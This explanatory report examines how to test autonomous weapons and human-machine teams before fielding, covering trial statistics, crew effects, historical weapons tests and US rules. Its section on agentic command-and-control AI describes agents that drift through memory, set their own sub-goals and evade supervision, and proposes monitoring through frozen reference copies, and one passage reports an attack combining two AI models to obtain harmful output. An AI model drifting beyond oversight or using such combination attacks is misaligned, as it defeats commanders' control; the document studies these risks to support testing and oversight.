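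If testers repeat a fault 123 times, the crew will soon learn that a silent aircraft is just part of the test. Testers therefore need to hide the faulty flights among normal ones and include some hostile aircraft that are also silent. If one friendly flight in ten has a dead transponder, 123 faulty flights require 1,230 friendly flights in total. Simulators could provide most of them.

#### Good systems can fail by chance

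Requiring a perfect score is harsh. If a battery's true error rate with dead transponders is 1 in 410, ten times better than the trial requires, it still has about a one in four chance of failing by making at least one error in 123 runs.

Organisers can allow one error if they extend the trial to about 195 runs. They have to choose this rule beforehand, because adding runs only after an error gives a bad system a second chance to pass. Wood warns that penalising every failure encourages developers to hide errors, so allowing an occasional error may lead them to report errors more honestly.

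### What else is known about the system

The rule of three uses only the trial's results, but engineers usually also have evidence from earlier versions, component tests and similar systems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to estimate how likely each possible failure rate is, then updating that estimate with the trial's results. This could let testers reach a conclusion with fewer runs. But if the manufacturer makes the initial estimate, its optimism affects the conclusion, so an independent evaluator should make it instead.

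The paper also warns that deliberately pessimistic figures can lead to bad decisions. A commander who treated 1 in 100 as the expected rate would plan for 410 shootdowns and might not deploy Patriot, which would expose troops to ballistic missiles. An old system can look safer than a new one just because people compare the old one's average error rate with the upper limit of the new one's.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that estimates grow more pessimistic as people combine upper limits. Suppose 300 runs produce none of ten kinds of error. The upper limit on the rate of each kind is 1 per cent, and adding the ten limits gives 10 per cent. But no run had any of these errors, so the limit for all ten kinds together is also 1 per cent.

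Armed forces already accept some risks that they can't measure by testing alone. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems containing explosives, which the US military fields after analysis puts the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm such figures directly, so engineers combine tests with other evidence to argue that the system is dependable.

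That approach should work well for some parts of a human-machine team, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a gun from turning towards friendly troops. It is much weaker for the people, because an engineer can calculate the load that will break a steel pin but not how often a tired operator will approve a wrong target.

### From the trial to the war

The calculations so far assume that wartime encounters resemble the trial runs. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, says it is normally wrong to assume that nothing changes, but that such calculations are still useful because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is clearly too optimistic. If a manufacturer claims an error rate below 1 in 10,000 based only on 300 clean runs, a buyer can reject the claim without asking how closely the trial resembled combat.

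#### Runs that are not independent

Three hundred runs provide less evidence if the same few crews carry them out. A careless crew may repeat its mistake all day, and a careful one may never make it. A common approximation for the number of independent runs is:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per crew, and r measures how alike one crew's runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ten crews do 30 runs each and r is 0.1, the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 unrelated runs. A trial with no errors then puts an upper limit of about 1 in 26 on the error rate, compared with 1 in 100 if all the runs were unrelated. Splitting the same 300 runs among 30 crews would lower the limit to about 1 in 53.

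Sparrow and colleagues expect autonomous machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways. Testers would therefore learn little more about a robot's classifier by putting ten copies of the robot in front of the same hedge than by putting one there. They would learn more by varying the hedges, light and weather.

#### An enemy who adapts

A failure rate describes how often a fault occurs when conditions arise by chance, but an enemy chooses the conditions. If a robot always mistakes a certain pattern of reflective tape for a friendly marking, it might meet that pattern by accident only once in 10,000 encounters. Once the enemy notices, every enemy vehicle may carry the tape, and the robot would then make the error in nearly every encounter.

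More random runs would be an inefficient way to find such a weakness, whereas a clever opposing force might find it in an afternoon. Testers should then fix it or guard against it, however rarely it appeared in the other runs. Wood argues that weapons testing is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine the system.

#### Crews who know they are being tested

Soldiers in a trial know that someone is recording them and that the organisers have probably planted a mistake, so they are likely to check the machine more carefully than they would on the fortieth quiet night of a deployment. If they catch 95 per cent of its errors in the trial but only 80 per cent later, four times as many errors get through.

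Organisers can't remove this effect completely, but they can measure part of it. Weeks after the trial, they could plant a few errors in routine simulator training without telling the crew which sessions contain them. If the crew caught a much smaller share of errors than in the trial, that would mean they had been more careful than usual during the trial.

#### Crews who leave

A trial's results also become less relevant as operators leave. If a third of a battery's operators leave each year, about 44 per cent of those who took part in the trial remain after two years. If the battery pairs operators at random, only about one in five two-person crews will then consist entirely of trial participants. Even if the equipment is the same, the army will be relying mostly on untested teams.

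An army could guard against this by testing new operators on the same planted errors and repeating part of the joint trial once a set share of the original crew has left.

### Retesting after software updates

An update can invalidate earlier test results even if it improves the system overall. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, compared two versions of Patriot's software in a test it reported on in April 2013. The newer version performed better against some threats and worse against others. In its fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E warned that the problems from that test could also affect the next version if the Army did not correct them.

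The strictest response to a software update is to discard the old runs and start counting again. If a manufacturer updates its software every month, a trial of 123 flights with this one fault becomes 1,476 flights a year. That might be feasible in a simulator but hardly with real aircraft.

A cheaper option is to repeat only the tests that the update could have affected. This works when engineers know which parts of the software depend on the change. A correction to the battery gauge should not affect how a robot recognises people, but retraining an image classifier to recognise a new enemy vehicle may change how it labels vehicles it used to get right. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 policy revision, urged the Pentagon to define how senior reviewers should handle retrained models.

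A sensible compromise would be to run the full set of simulated faults after every update, and to bring the soldiers back when the update changes what the machine tells them or when it will act. Even an update that only makes the machine more accurate can affect the team, because operators may begin to check it less.

### AI agents that change between tests

Some systems can change without any update. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which tools and information to use. It may remember earlier tasks or delegate work to other agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

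In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

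| What ordinary testing assumes | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two plans that look alike can have very different consequences |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent picks some of its sources while it is running |
| The tools and systems it connects to stay the same | It may gain new tools or helper agents after certification |
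| Repeated runs are independent samples from a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory can change its behaviour under the same software version |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent sets its own sub-goals and may reorder priorities |
| Parts that work alone are a good guide to how they work together | Agents pass each other messages that no tester specified |
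| A person can supervise the system | It may be hard to understand, and too fast for anyone to check |

The fifth assumption matters most for retesting. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent hands over its observations mixed with its earlier inferences, and the officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour has drifted since certification, but nobody has installed new software, so nothing prompts a retest.

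Richard and colleagues find that the public record doesn't support broad claims such as "this system is safe to use". With better-developed methods, it could support narrower ones:

- **A limited role.** The army claims only that the agent works for a stated task under stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes for one brigade.
- **Sound steps as well as sound answers.** Testers check the whole sequence of actions. For instance, transferring a maintenance unit and transferring the unit that protects the main attack may both count as "reassign one unit", but the second could leave the attackers exposed.
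- **Enforced rules.** Separate software blocks certain actions before they happen, such as any order that lacks a commander's approval. Engineers can enforce a precise rule far more easily than a vague goal like "follow the commander's intent".
- **Known variation.** Testers repeat a task from the same starting point, including the same memory, to learn how much the results normally vary. They can then recognise a real change later.

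The paper also suggests keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically giving it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If their answers diverge, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. Test results could also carry an expiry condition, with a named authority responsible for what happens when they lapse, so that somebody has to keep renewing the decision to field the system.

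These are good reasons to doubt that an agent's test results will hold in war, but they don't show how often those results fail. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent themselves. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The paper also leaves out simpler systems, so much of it does not apply to Patriot or to a drone with a fixed image classifier.

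The paper's largest gap is human supervision, which it identifies as a problem but leaves to future work to measure. This is partly because testers can't judge whether an operator relies on an agent appropriately until they know how the agent normally behaves. An armed human-machine team depends heavily on that judgement.

### Accidents nobody could foresee

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, small failures combine in unexpected ways, and one leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

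The F/A-18 shootdown fits his argument well because the standby arrangement that led to it was itself a safeguard. Richard and colleagues cite a newer example of an unexpected combination, an experiment with two AI models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got harmful results 43 per cent of the time by using the two together.

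If Perrow is right, an army can't make a human-machine team safe by running more trials. It would do better to give people more time and space to recover, for example by making a robot wait longer before firing or keeping it further from friendly soldiers. But a robot that waits longer may let an enemy shoot first.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed this record to constant practice, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem act on it, regardless of rank. Carriers have few serious accidents even though their crews change all the time, which suggests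 that a team can stay reliable despite turnover if it keeps training.

The *Gettysburg* shootdown gives some support to both sides. The cruiser was protecting a carrier, the kind of organisation the Berkeley group admired, yet it fired on the carrier's own jets. A follower of Perrow could point to the combination of faulty IFF, an unreliable data link and aircraft returning to land. The Berkeley group's supporters could reply that the cruiser had spent too little time with the strike group to develop the habits that make carriers reliable.

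Both theories can explain the same accident afterwards, but this is a weakness because neither predicts how often such accidents will happen. They do suggest that organisers of a joint trial could combine two unrelated faults that the crew has never seen together, then record how often the team stops the machine before it does harm. A team that recovers from most of these surprises has a better chance of recovering from ones the organisers did not foresee.

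## What does the history of weapons testing say for and against testing first?

Two American weapons are strong historical evidence for testing first. US submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo that the Navy had never tested realistically, and its faults were not corrected until 1943. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, after tests showed that it could not protect troops from helicopters. The JSTARS radar aircraft and the Predator drone are examples that support fielding early. JSTARS went to the 1991 Gulf War as a prototype, and US forces used the Predator widely even though it had failed its operational test. These cases suggest that armed forces should test a weapon realistically before depending on it, but that a machine that only gathers information can be worth using long before it passes its tests.

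### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo US submarines carried when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and it had three serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to sense a ship's hull and detonate the torpedo underneath it, often went off too early. Its contact trigger, meant for direct hits, often failed when the torpedo struck squarely. According to Matthews (2011), *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, the Navy did not fix all three until 21 months into the war.

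The Navy had fired the torpedo many times at its range in Newport, Rhode Island. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance (the Navy office in charge of weapons), explains why those tests missed the depth error. Engineers wanted to recover the expensive torpedoes, so they replaced the warhead with an exercise head that made the torpedo float at the end of its run. As the bureau put more explosive into the real warhead, the test torpedoes became less like the ones crews would fire in war.

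The instrument that measured each test torpedo's depth was also wrong. It calculated depth from water pressure, but it sat where the pressure was misleading. The mechanism that steered the torpedo to its depth had a similar problem, so the two agreed even though both were wrong. Engineers occasionally checked the depth independently by firing torpedoes through nets, but they trusted the instrument when the results differed.

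A warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned. Many surfaced with mud on their noses, although the water was 90 feet deep. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

The magnetic exploder had even less realistic testing. In May 1926, a torpedo fitted with it sank an old submarine. The official history attributes the sinking to the first shot, while the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live tests that year, one of which failed. In both accounts, the Navy never ran another live test before the war. One failure in two shots is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The bureau also kept the exploder secret from the fleet until 1941, so crews had almost no chance to find its faults in peacetime. According to the official history, they reported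 those faults quickly once they had the device, which is a good argument for giving new equipment to its users early, before they have to use it in combat.

Combat eventually exposed all three faults, but each one hid the next. While the torpedoes ran far too deep, nobody could tell that the exploder was unreliable. Once crews corrected the depth, it became obvious that some torpedoes were exploding early. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope, though, so estimates of how many did so varied. Submariners put the figure at 10 per cent of their shots, and the bureau at no more than 2 per cent. In July 1943, the Pacific Fleet's commander ordered most of his crews to switch off the magnetic feature, which exposed the full extent of the third fault. That day, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker and then hit it again and again with torpedoes that didn't explode.

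Simple tests then settled questions that months of combat reports had left open. Firing torpedoes through nets in the summer of 1942 confirmed the depth error. A year later, submariners at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. They found that a square hit jammed the firing pin, and fixed the problem with a lighter pin. Official statistics had been reassuring, with one mid-1943 report counting only nine contact-trigger failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, a figure the official history rejects.

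The Navy still had reason to use the Mark 14 in the war. It had nothing better in quantity, and according to the official history, even the faulty torpedo got better results than British or German ones. The Navy's mistake was not firing a few more live shots during 15 years of peace, which could have found the faults. In 1943, the bureau's chief, Admiral Blandy, ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device until the device had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions.

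### How operational testing became independent

Blandy's rule covered only torpedoes. A generation later, in 1969, a panel of the US president's science advisers made the same argument, writing that adequate testing would have exposed "most of our previous failures to be prepared for wars we fight". The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which was reviewing the whole Pentagon, then had its staff examine operational testing.

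The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) criticised a growing tendency to treat meeting technical specifications as proof that a weapon would work in combat. It also objected that the Army's testers belonged to the command that developed its equipment, whereas the Navy had a separate test force that reported to its most senior officer. The staff recommended a civilian-led test group in the office of the Secretary of Defense.

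The services had already resisted similar ideas. The Army had twice reviewed its arrangement and kept it, arguing that its testers had enough integrity to stay objective and that their place in the hierarchy was only an administrative convenience. In 1968, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, rejected a proposal for a small agency to run tests involving several services, saying that the necessary capability already existed. The staff report flatly contradicted this, but the chiefs had some reason to be wary. They had just closed a joint task force on low-level flying that had spent about $80 million and produced very little, although its defenders argued that it had been about to deliver results.

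The staff report also conceded that operational tests usually came too late to decide whether production should start, because testers needed finished equipment. Building true prototypes first, an approach that became known as "fly before you buy", would solve this.

In 1971, Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results. The Pentagon also told each service to set up a test agency independent of both the developers and the eventual users, according to a National Academies history. Critics still thought testing was too weak. At a Senate hearing in June 1983, Senator William Roth said that a weapons project "creates a momentum of its own" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why Weapon Systems Are Inadequately Tested*, 2019). Contractors want to reach production, and officials have staked their reputations on it. Roth did not object to speed, provided someone independent checked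 the weapon. A month later, in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Asman (1983) warned that rushed and doubtful weapons were eroding public support for defence spending.

That September, Congress created the operational test office now known as DOT&E. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and must assess major weapons before full production begins. DOT&E has said its founding embodied "fly before you buy".

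*Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire Again*, by the campaign group POGO, says that the defence industry fought the law desperately. Later opposition focused on delay and expense. In the 1990s, according to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, the Pentagon proposed changing the office's practices so that it could field weapons faster and more cheaply. These are fair concerns, but POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* cites a later GAO finding that operational testing accounts for a relatively small share of a programme's cost.

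### The Sergeant York gun

One of the new office's first big cases was the Sergeant York, an armoured vehicle whose radar and computer aimed its twin 40mm guns. It had a crew of three and was supposed to protect front-line troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft.

The Army hoped to field the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in about six and a half years, much faster than usual. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to save time by combining an existing tank chassis, radar and guns, and by leaving much of the testing until after production had begun. The contract fixed prices for the first three batches only if the Army ordered by certain dates. This held down costs, but it put pressure on officials to buy before they knew whether the gun worked. The Army approved production in May 1982. The government was still testing how well the gun identified friend or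 foe and coped with jamming in 1984, according to GAO testimony that year.

In the development test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, but the failures were important. Two were failures to correctly identify certain incoming objects, the details of which are classified. The system that powered and moved the guns averaged 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260.

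The operational test consisted of 51 valid mock battles, each lasting half an hour. To pass, the Sergeant York had to reduce losses from air attack by at least 27 per cent compared with the Vulcan, the gun it would replace. Four groups then assessed the results:

| Evaluator | How it used the results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Gave most weight to more than 1,200 chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
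| Army operational test agency | Excluded battles in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the pass mark, though the pass mark had limitations |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | Used the results of the battles | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| The Pentagon's new test office | Reviewed the same data as the Army | Ineffective, and out of action too often |

The Pentagon objected to GAO's description of the Army's work as three separate evaluations, and said the last one used better data. But excluding battles afterward is risky even for a good reason, because the people choosing what to exclude already know the results. The 1,200 engagements were also not independent, since many took place in the same battle.

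The disagreement was narrower than it looks, because the Army accepted that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters, which could attack from beyond its range. The gun was available for use at most 64 per cent of the time, and the requirement was 90 per cent. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of the planned 614 guns. He said the improvements over existing weapons were not worth the additional cost (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

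Cancellation left troops with the Vulcan, which even the new test office thought was somewhat worse, but it stopped the Army from spending billions more. The programme had already cost $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Time magazine put the cost of the final series of tests at $54 million, about 3 per cent of that. If the Army had run a similar test on prototypes, it could have learned about the range problem before buying any guns.

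The programme fell behind schedule even though the tests were postponed. By the time it was cancelled, the Army expected to field the gun three and a half years later than planned. GAO could not say how much of the delay came from the acquisition strategy and how much from the technology.

The same auditors found that a similar strategy had worked for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army fielded in just over six years. It was simpler because it did not have to find its own targets or hit moving ones, and its schedule included an operational test before full production. Both differences are relevant to autonomous weapons, since these do have to find their own targets.

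#### The popular stories

The Sergeant York is also famous for mishaps that are harder to confirm. The Gnomon Chronicles web page *M247 Sergeant York (nonfiction)* says, without giving a source, that a prototype aimed its guns at a stand full of visiting officers and politicians in February 1982. Defense Media Network repeats a story that the radar mistook a latrine fan for a target. GAO's account of the gun's test failures mentions neither incident. They may have happened, but they shouldn't count as evidence.

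Congressman Denny Smith made a more serious allegation, that the Army had faked results, including by fitting target drones with radar reflectors to make them easier to detect. John Krings, the director of the new test office, wrote to Smith that the limitations of the live-fire tests "were and still are significant", according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Krings's statement confirms that the tests had weaknesses, but not that anyone cheated.

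### JSTARS in the Gulf and Bosnia

JSTARS was a converted airliner whose radar could track ground vehicles over a wide area. In December 1990, the only two prototypes were midway through development testing when the order came to prepare them for war with Iraq. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint STARS Does Its Stuff* describes a three-week rush to install matching equipment and software in both aircraft. There were no trained operators, so 70 soldiers and airmen had to learn the job, and employees of the manufacturer went to war with them.

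Even the Pentagon's test office later acknowledged that JSTARS had been useful in the Gulf. Holding it back until it passed an operational test would have deprived commanders of its information throughout the war. But the manufacturer's staff were on board, so its performance was weak evidence of how well an ordinary unit would operate it.

The operational test of JSTARS was due to begin in late 1995, but the aircraft were needed for the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, so testers evaluated them there instead. The testers could observe real operations, but they had little chance to see JSTARS direct attacks because peacekeepers carried out so few. FlightGlobal quotes the test office's conclusion that "many of the required capabilities of JSTARS have not yet been demonstrated". GAO's *Joint STARS Production Decision* (1996) adds that the testing may not have been realistic or unbiased.

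The Pentagon approved full production anyway. According to GAO's *Tactical Intelligence*, neither the tests nor the performance in Bosnia supported that decision. GAO also reports that the White House was trying to persuade NATO to choose JSTARS as its common system that autumn. That campaign gave the government another reason to show confidence in the system. As the 1983 law required, the test office sent Congress its report before the Pentagon approved production, but the law didn't force decision-makers to act on the warning. GAO recommended that later tests fill the gaps, and it records that the Pentagon did so.

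JSTARS had shown that it could be valuable in two operations, but these were less demanding than the tests and did not refute the testers, who wanted to know whether the aircraft could do everything the Air Force was paying for. Early claims of wartime success also need checking. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims about the performance of the F-117 stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs in the Gulf were overstated or unverifiable, as the Army's first figures for Patriot had been.

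### The Predator drone

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that sent video to a crew on the ground. US forces were already using it over the Balkans in the 1990s, before its operational test in October 2000. DOT&E issued its report on the test in September 2001, the month of the attacks on New York and Washington. DOT&E found the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*.

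CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001) reports that rain made the Predator drone less accurate at locating targets and interfered with its communications, and that its low speed and altitude made it easy to shoot down. The Air Force had lost about 20 by then, most of them over enemy territory.

The United States nevertheless used Predator more and more. This was consistent with the test's findings, because users got value from the drone by working around its faults. According to AccessWDUN, the September report by the test office's director, Thomas Christie, said many well-known flaws remained and users coped with them, for example by keeping the drones on the ground unless the weather was perfect. That was a real limitation, but commanders could accept it.

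The word "ineffective" was therefore easy to misread. Suppose a commander needs video on 90 days out of 100, and a drone can provide it on only 50. The drone fails the requirement, but a commander with no other source of video still gains 50 days of it. In his report, Christie compared Predator with what the military had asked for and acknowledged that the drone had military value. The Sergeant York, by contrast, was compared directly with the gun it would replace. A report that makes both comparisons would be harder to misunderstand.

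Losing a Predator was also relatively cheap, and nobody was on board. DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* put the cost of one aircraft at less than $3.5 million, so 20 of them cost less than $70 million. CounterPunch claimed that crashes during testing alone had cost hundreds of millions, but it based this on a price of $25 million per aircraft.

The 2000 test covered only the unarmed Predator. Engineers first launched a Hellfire missile from a Predator in 2001, and the drone later became famous for firing missiles. Its success as a weapon therefore doesn't show that the testers were wrong. The unarmed version did succeed as a scout, but that doesn't show that an armed drone is safe to field without a test.

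### A biased sample

The Mark 14, the Sergeant York, JSTARS and Predator can show what is possible, but not how often testing first is the better choice. People remember the first two because they failed and the last two because they succeeded. People write little about weapons that passed their tests and then worked, or weapons that the Army rushed into service and quietly stopped using. The hardest cases to find are those in which a test delayed something useful and soldiers died without it.

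Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), written after the Pentagon had suspended purchases of the Sergeant York, called it one of very few weapons since the Second World War to be halted because it didn't work. By then, the weapon's critics included GAO, the Congressional Budget Office and the Pentagon's inspector general.

Audits that cover several programmes are less affected by this bias. In 1985, GAO found that two missiles and the B-1B bomber had also entered production without enough operational testing, and that reports to Congress had omitted or misrepresented some results. This is good evidence that the problem was common, but it doesn't show how many of those weapons would have failed in war.

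### What carries over to autonomous systems

Most of these machines did not choose targets, which limits what they can teach about ones that do.

| System | The machine's part in an attack | Main danger if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | The crew aimed it, and the exploder determined when to detonate | The enemy escaped, or was alerted to the submarine |
| Sergeant York | A radar and computer aimed the guns and helped identify objects | Aircraft attacked the troops it was protecting |
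| JSTARS | It showed people where vehicles were moving | Commanders acted on a wrong or incomplete picture |
| Predator, as tested | It sent video to people on the ground | The crew lost the drone or missed a target |

If testers use a robot's own camera and classifier to count how many friendly soldiers it aimed at, they will miss every soldier the robot mistook for an enemy. This is similar to relying on the Mark 14's misleading depth instrument. Testers need a separate record of where everyone was, such as data from trackers the robot can't access.

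The torpedo's history also supports retesting after changes. In the late 1930s, engineers at Newport found that the firing pin could stick, and fitted a stronger spring. The spring worked until the Navy made its torpedoes faster. The greater force of impact brought the problem back, and nobody noticed until the war. A software update can undo an earlier fix in the same way.

The Sergeant York's chassis, radar and guns had all worked elsewhere, but combining them was harder than the Army expected. An army that mounts a proven gun on a proven vehicle and adds a commercially available image classifier should expect similar trouble, in addition to any problems with how the system works alongside soldiers.

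The success of Predator and JSTARS carries over best to unarmed scouts, because users of both systems could ignore a poor picture or wait for better weather. A platoon can't work around an armed robot that occasionally mistakes it for the enemy, because the soldiers may not discover the fault until the robot fires on them. Christie made a related point in DOT&E's first annual report after the September 11 attacks, warning that there may not be enough time in war to get a weapon right.

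Much of the Navy's 21-month delay in fixing its torpedoes came from working out what was wrong and persuading the bureau to believe its crews. The final repair was a lighter pin and a stronger spring. Software updates have weakened one old argument for testing first, because they can fix some faults faster than the physical changes the torpedoes needed, but quicker repairs would have saved the Navy only part of the 21 months.

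The old cases make testing look more effective than it may be for autonomous weapons. The Mark 14 torpedo ran ten feet too deep on average, so almost any accurate measurement would have revealed the error. A classifier's rare mistakes are much harder to find. These cases also provide little evidence about how often operators catch a machine's mistakes.

On the other hand, late testing, which worried the Blue Ribbon staff, should be easier to avoid now. Testers in 1970 often had to wait until an expensive aircraft or vehicle was close to production. An army can now install an early version of a robot's software on a cheap vehicle, disconnect the gun and send the vehicle out with a platoon before ordering any production models.

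## What do the rules require before fielding?

US rules require the armed services to test autonomous weapons realistically before fielding them, and to evaluate the people and the machine together. But neither of the two main rules calls for a trial with the unit that will receive a weapon, or with the units that will fight beside it. The more important of the two may change soon, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. By early December, no new version was public.

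### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, munitions that a person steers to the target, or unarmed vehicles and aircraft. The directive therefore does not apply to an unarmed robot that scouts for a platoon, even if the platoon fires at whatever the robot labels as hostile.

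Every weapon the directive covers must go through developmental and operational tests, regardless of how the service buys it. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator.

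The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. That is sensible, because a weapon that never fires can't protect anyone, but the definition lets officials decide what is acceptable after they have seen the results. One service might accept 300 encounters without a failure while another requires 3,000. An under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none.

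The directive's definition of failure includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction and degraded communications, which cover much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003. The services must establish training and tactics for each weapon and certify that its operators have learned them. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that displays, tactics and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

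That last requirement is the closest the directive comes to mandating a joint trial. The text would allow an official to refuse to sign until ordinary soldiers had caught planted errors in a force-on-force trial, or to accept a short exercise with a single well-prepared crew.

#### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, when the officials check the test plans, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, when they check the test results. The director of operational testing has no vote, but the test office has a seat on the working group that advises the officials.

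A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The list does not include changes in the friendly forces working with the weapon, so the rules might not require a new review if an army moved an approved robot from a unit that had trained with it for a year to one that had never used it.

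Many weapons are exempt from senior review altogether. Applying the directive to some systems from earlier examples gives these results:

| System | Must the service test it under the directive? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone in the trench attack, whose target the company commander selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| The two farm robots, which choose human targets inside a zone | Yes | Yes, twice |
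| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Yes | Probably not, because supervised weapons that defend bases against fast or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects, not people |
| An unarmed scout robot | No | No |

The exemptions depend mainly on who selects the target and how quickly the defenders must act, not on the danger to friendly troops, so they would probably cover both the imaginary drone that bombed its own platoon and the real system that killed three Allied airmen. There is still a good reason for them, because semi-autonomous weapons include ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, and reviewing all of those would leave three busy officials less time for weapons that are really new. Exempt weapons must still pass their tests.

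The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing, so a service that obtains one must still test the weapon. But the three officials would not check those tests before soldiers received the weapon.

### Testing the team

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, which took effect in December 2024, also covers unarmed systems, so it applies to the scout robot if the robot relies on AI or acts autonomously. Under the manual, each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. The services' operational test agencies then carry out the evaluation, which should include measuring operators' mental and physical state.

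However, the manual does not require a trial with a neighbouring platoon or an allied ship. Testers could evaluate the trench drone with its operator, find that the two worked well together, and meet the manual's requirements without ever sending an assault platoon towards the target. They would then miss the clash between the drone's rule and the platoon's.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. This exclusion has become a large gap since 2024. It leaves out AI agents built on language models, and the Pentagon is already building its Agent Network for commanders. Other test rules still apply to such systems, and Directive 3000.09 would cover an armed one, but neither provides the missing test methods.

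For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual. The Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems also supports early work with users, and describes testing of teaming and calibrated trust as critical to avoiding costly rework. But the guidebook is advisory, so a programme manager who is short of time can ignore it.

### The overdue revision

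The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and calls for a review of the directive every year. Trump signed it on 5 June, so the deadline for the update was 3 September. Three months later, the 2023 text is still the latest public version, so any change to the testing requirements has not been published.

The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed the directive without publishing the result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. It does not require him to tell the public. The military revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI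 In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to supervisory control.

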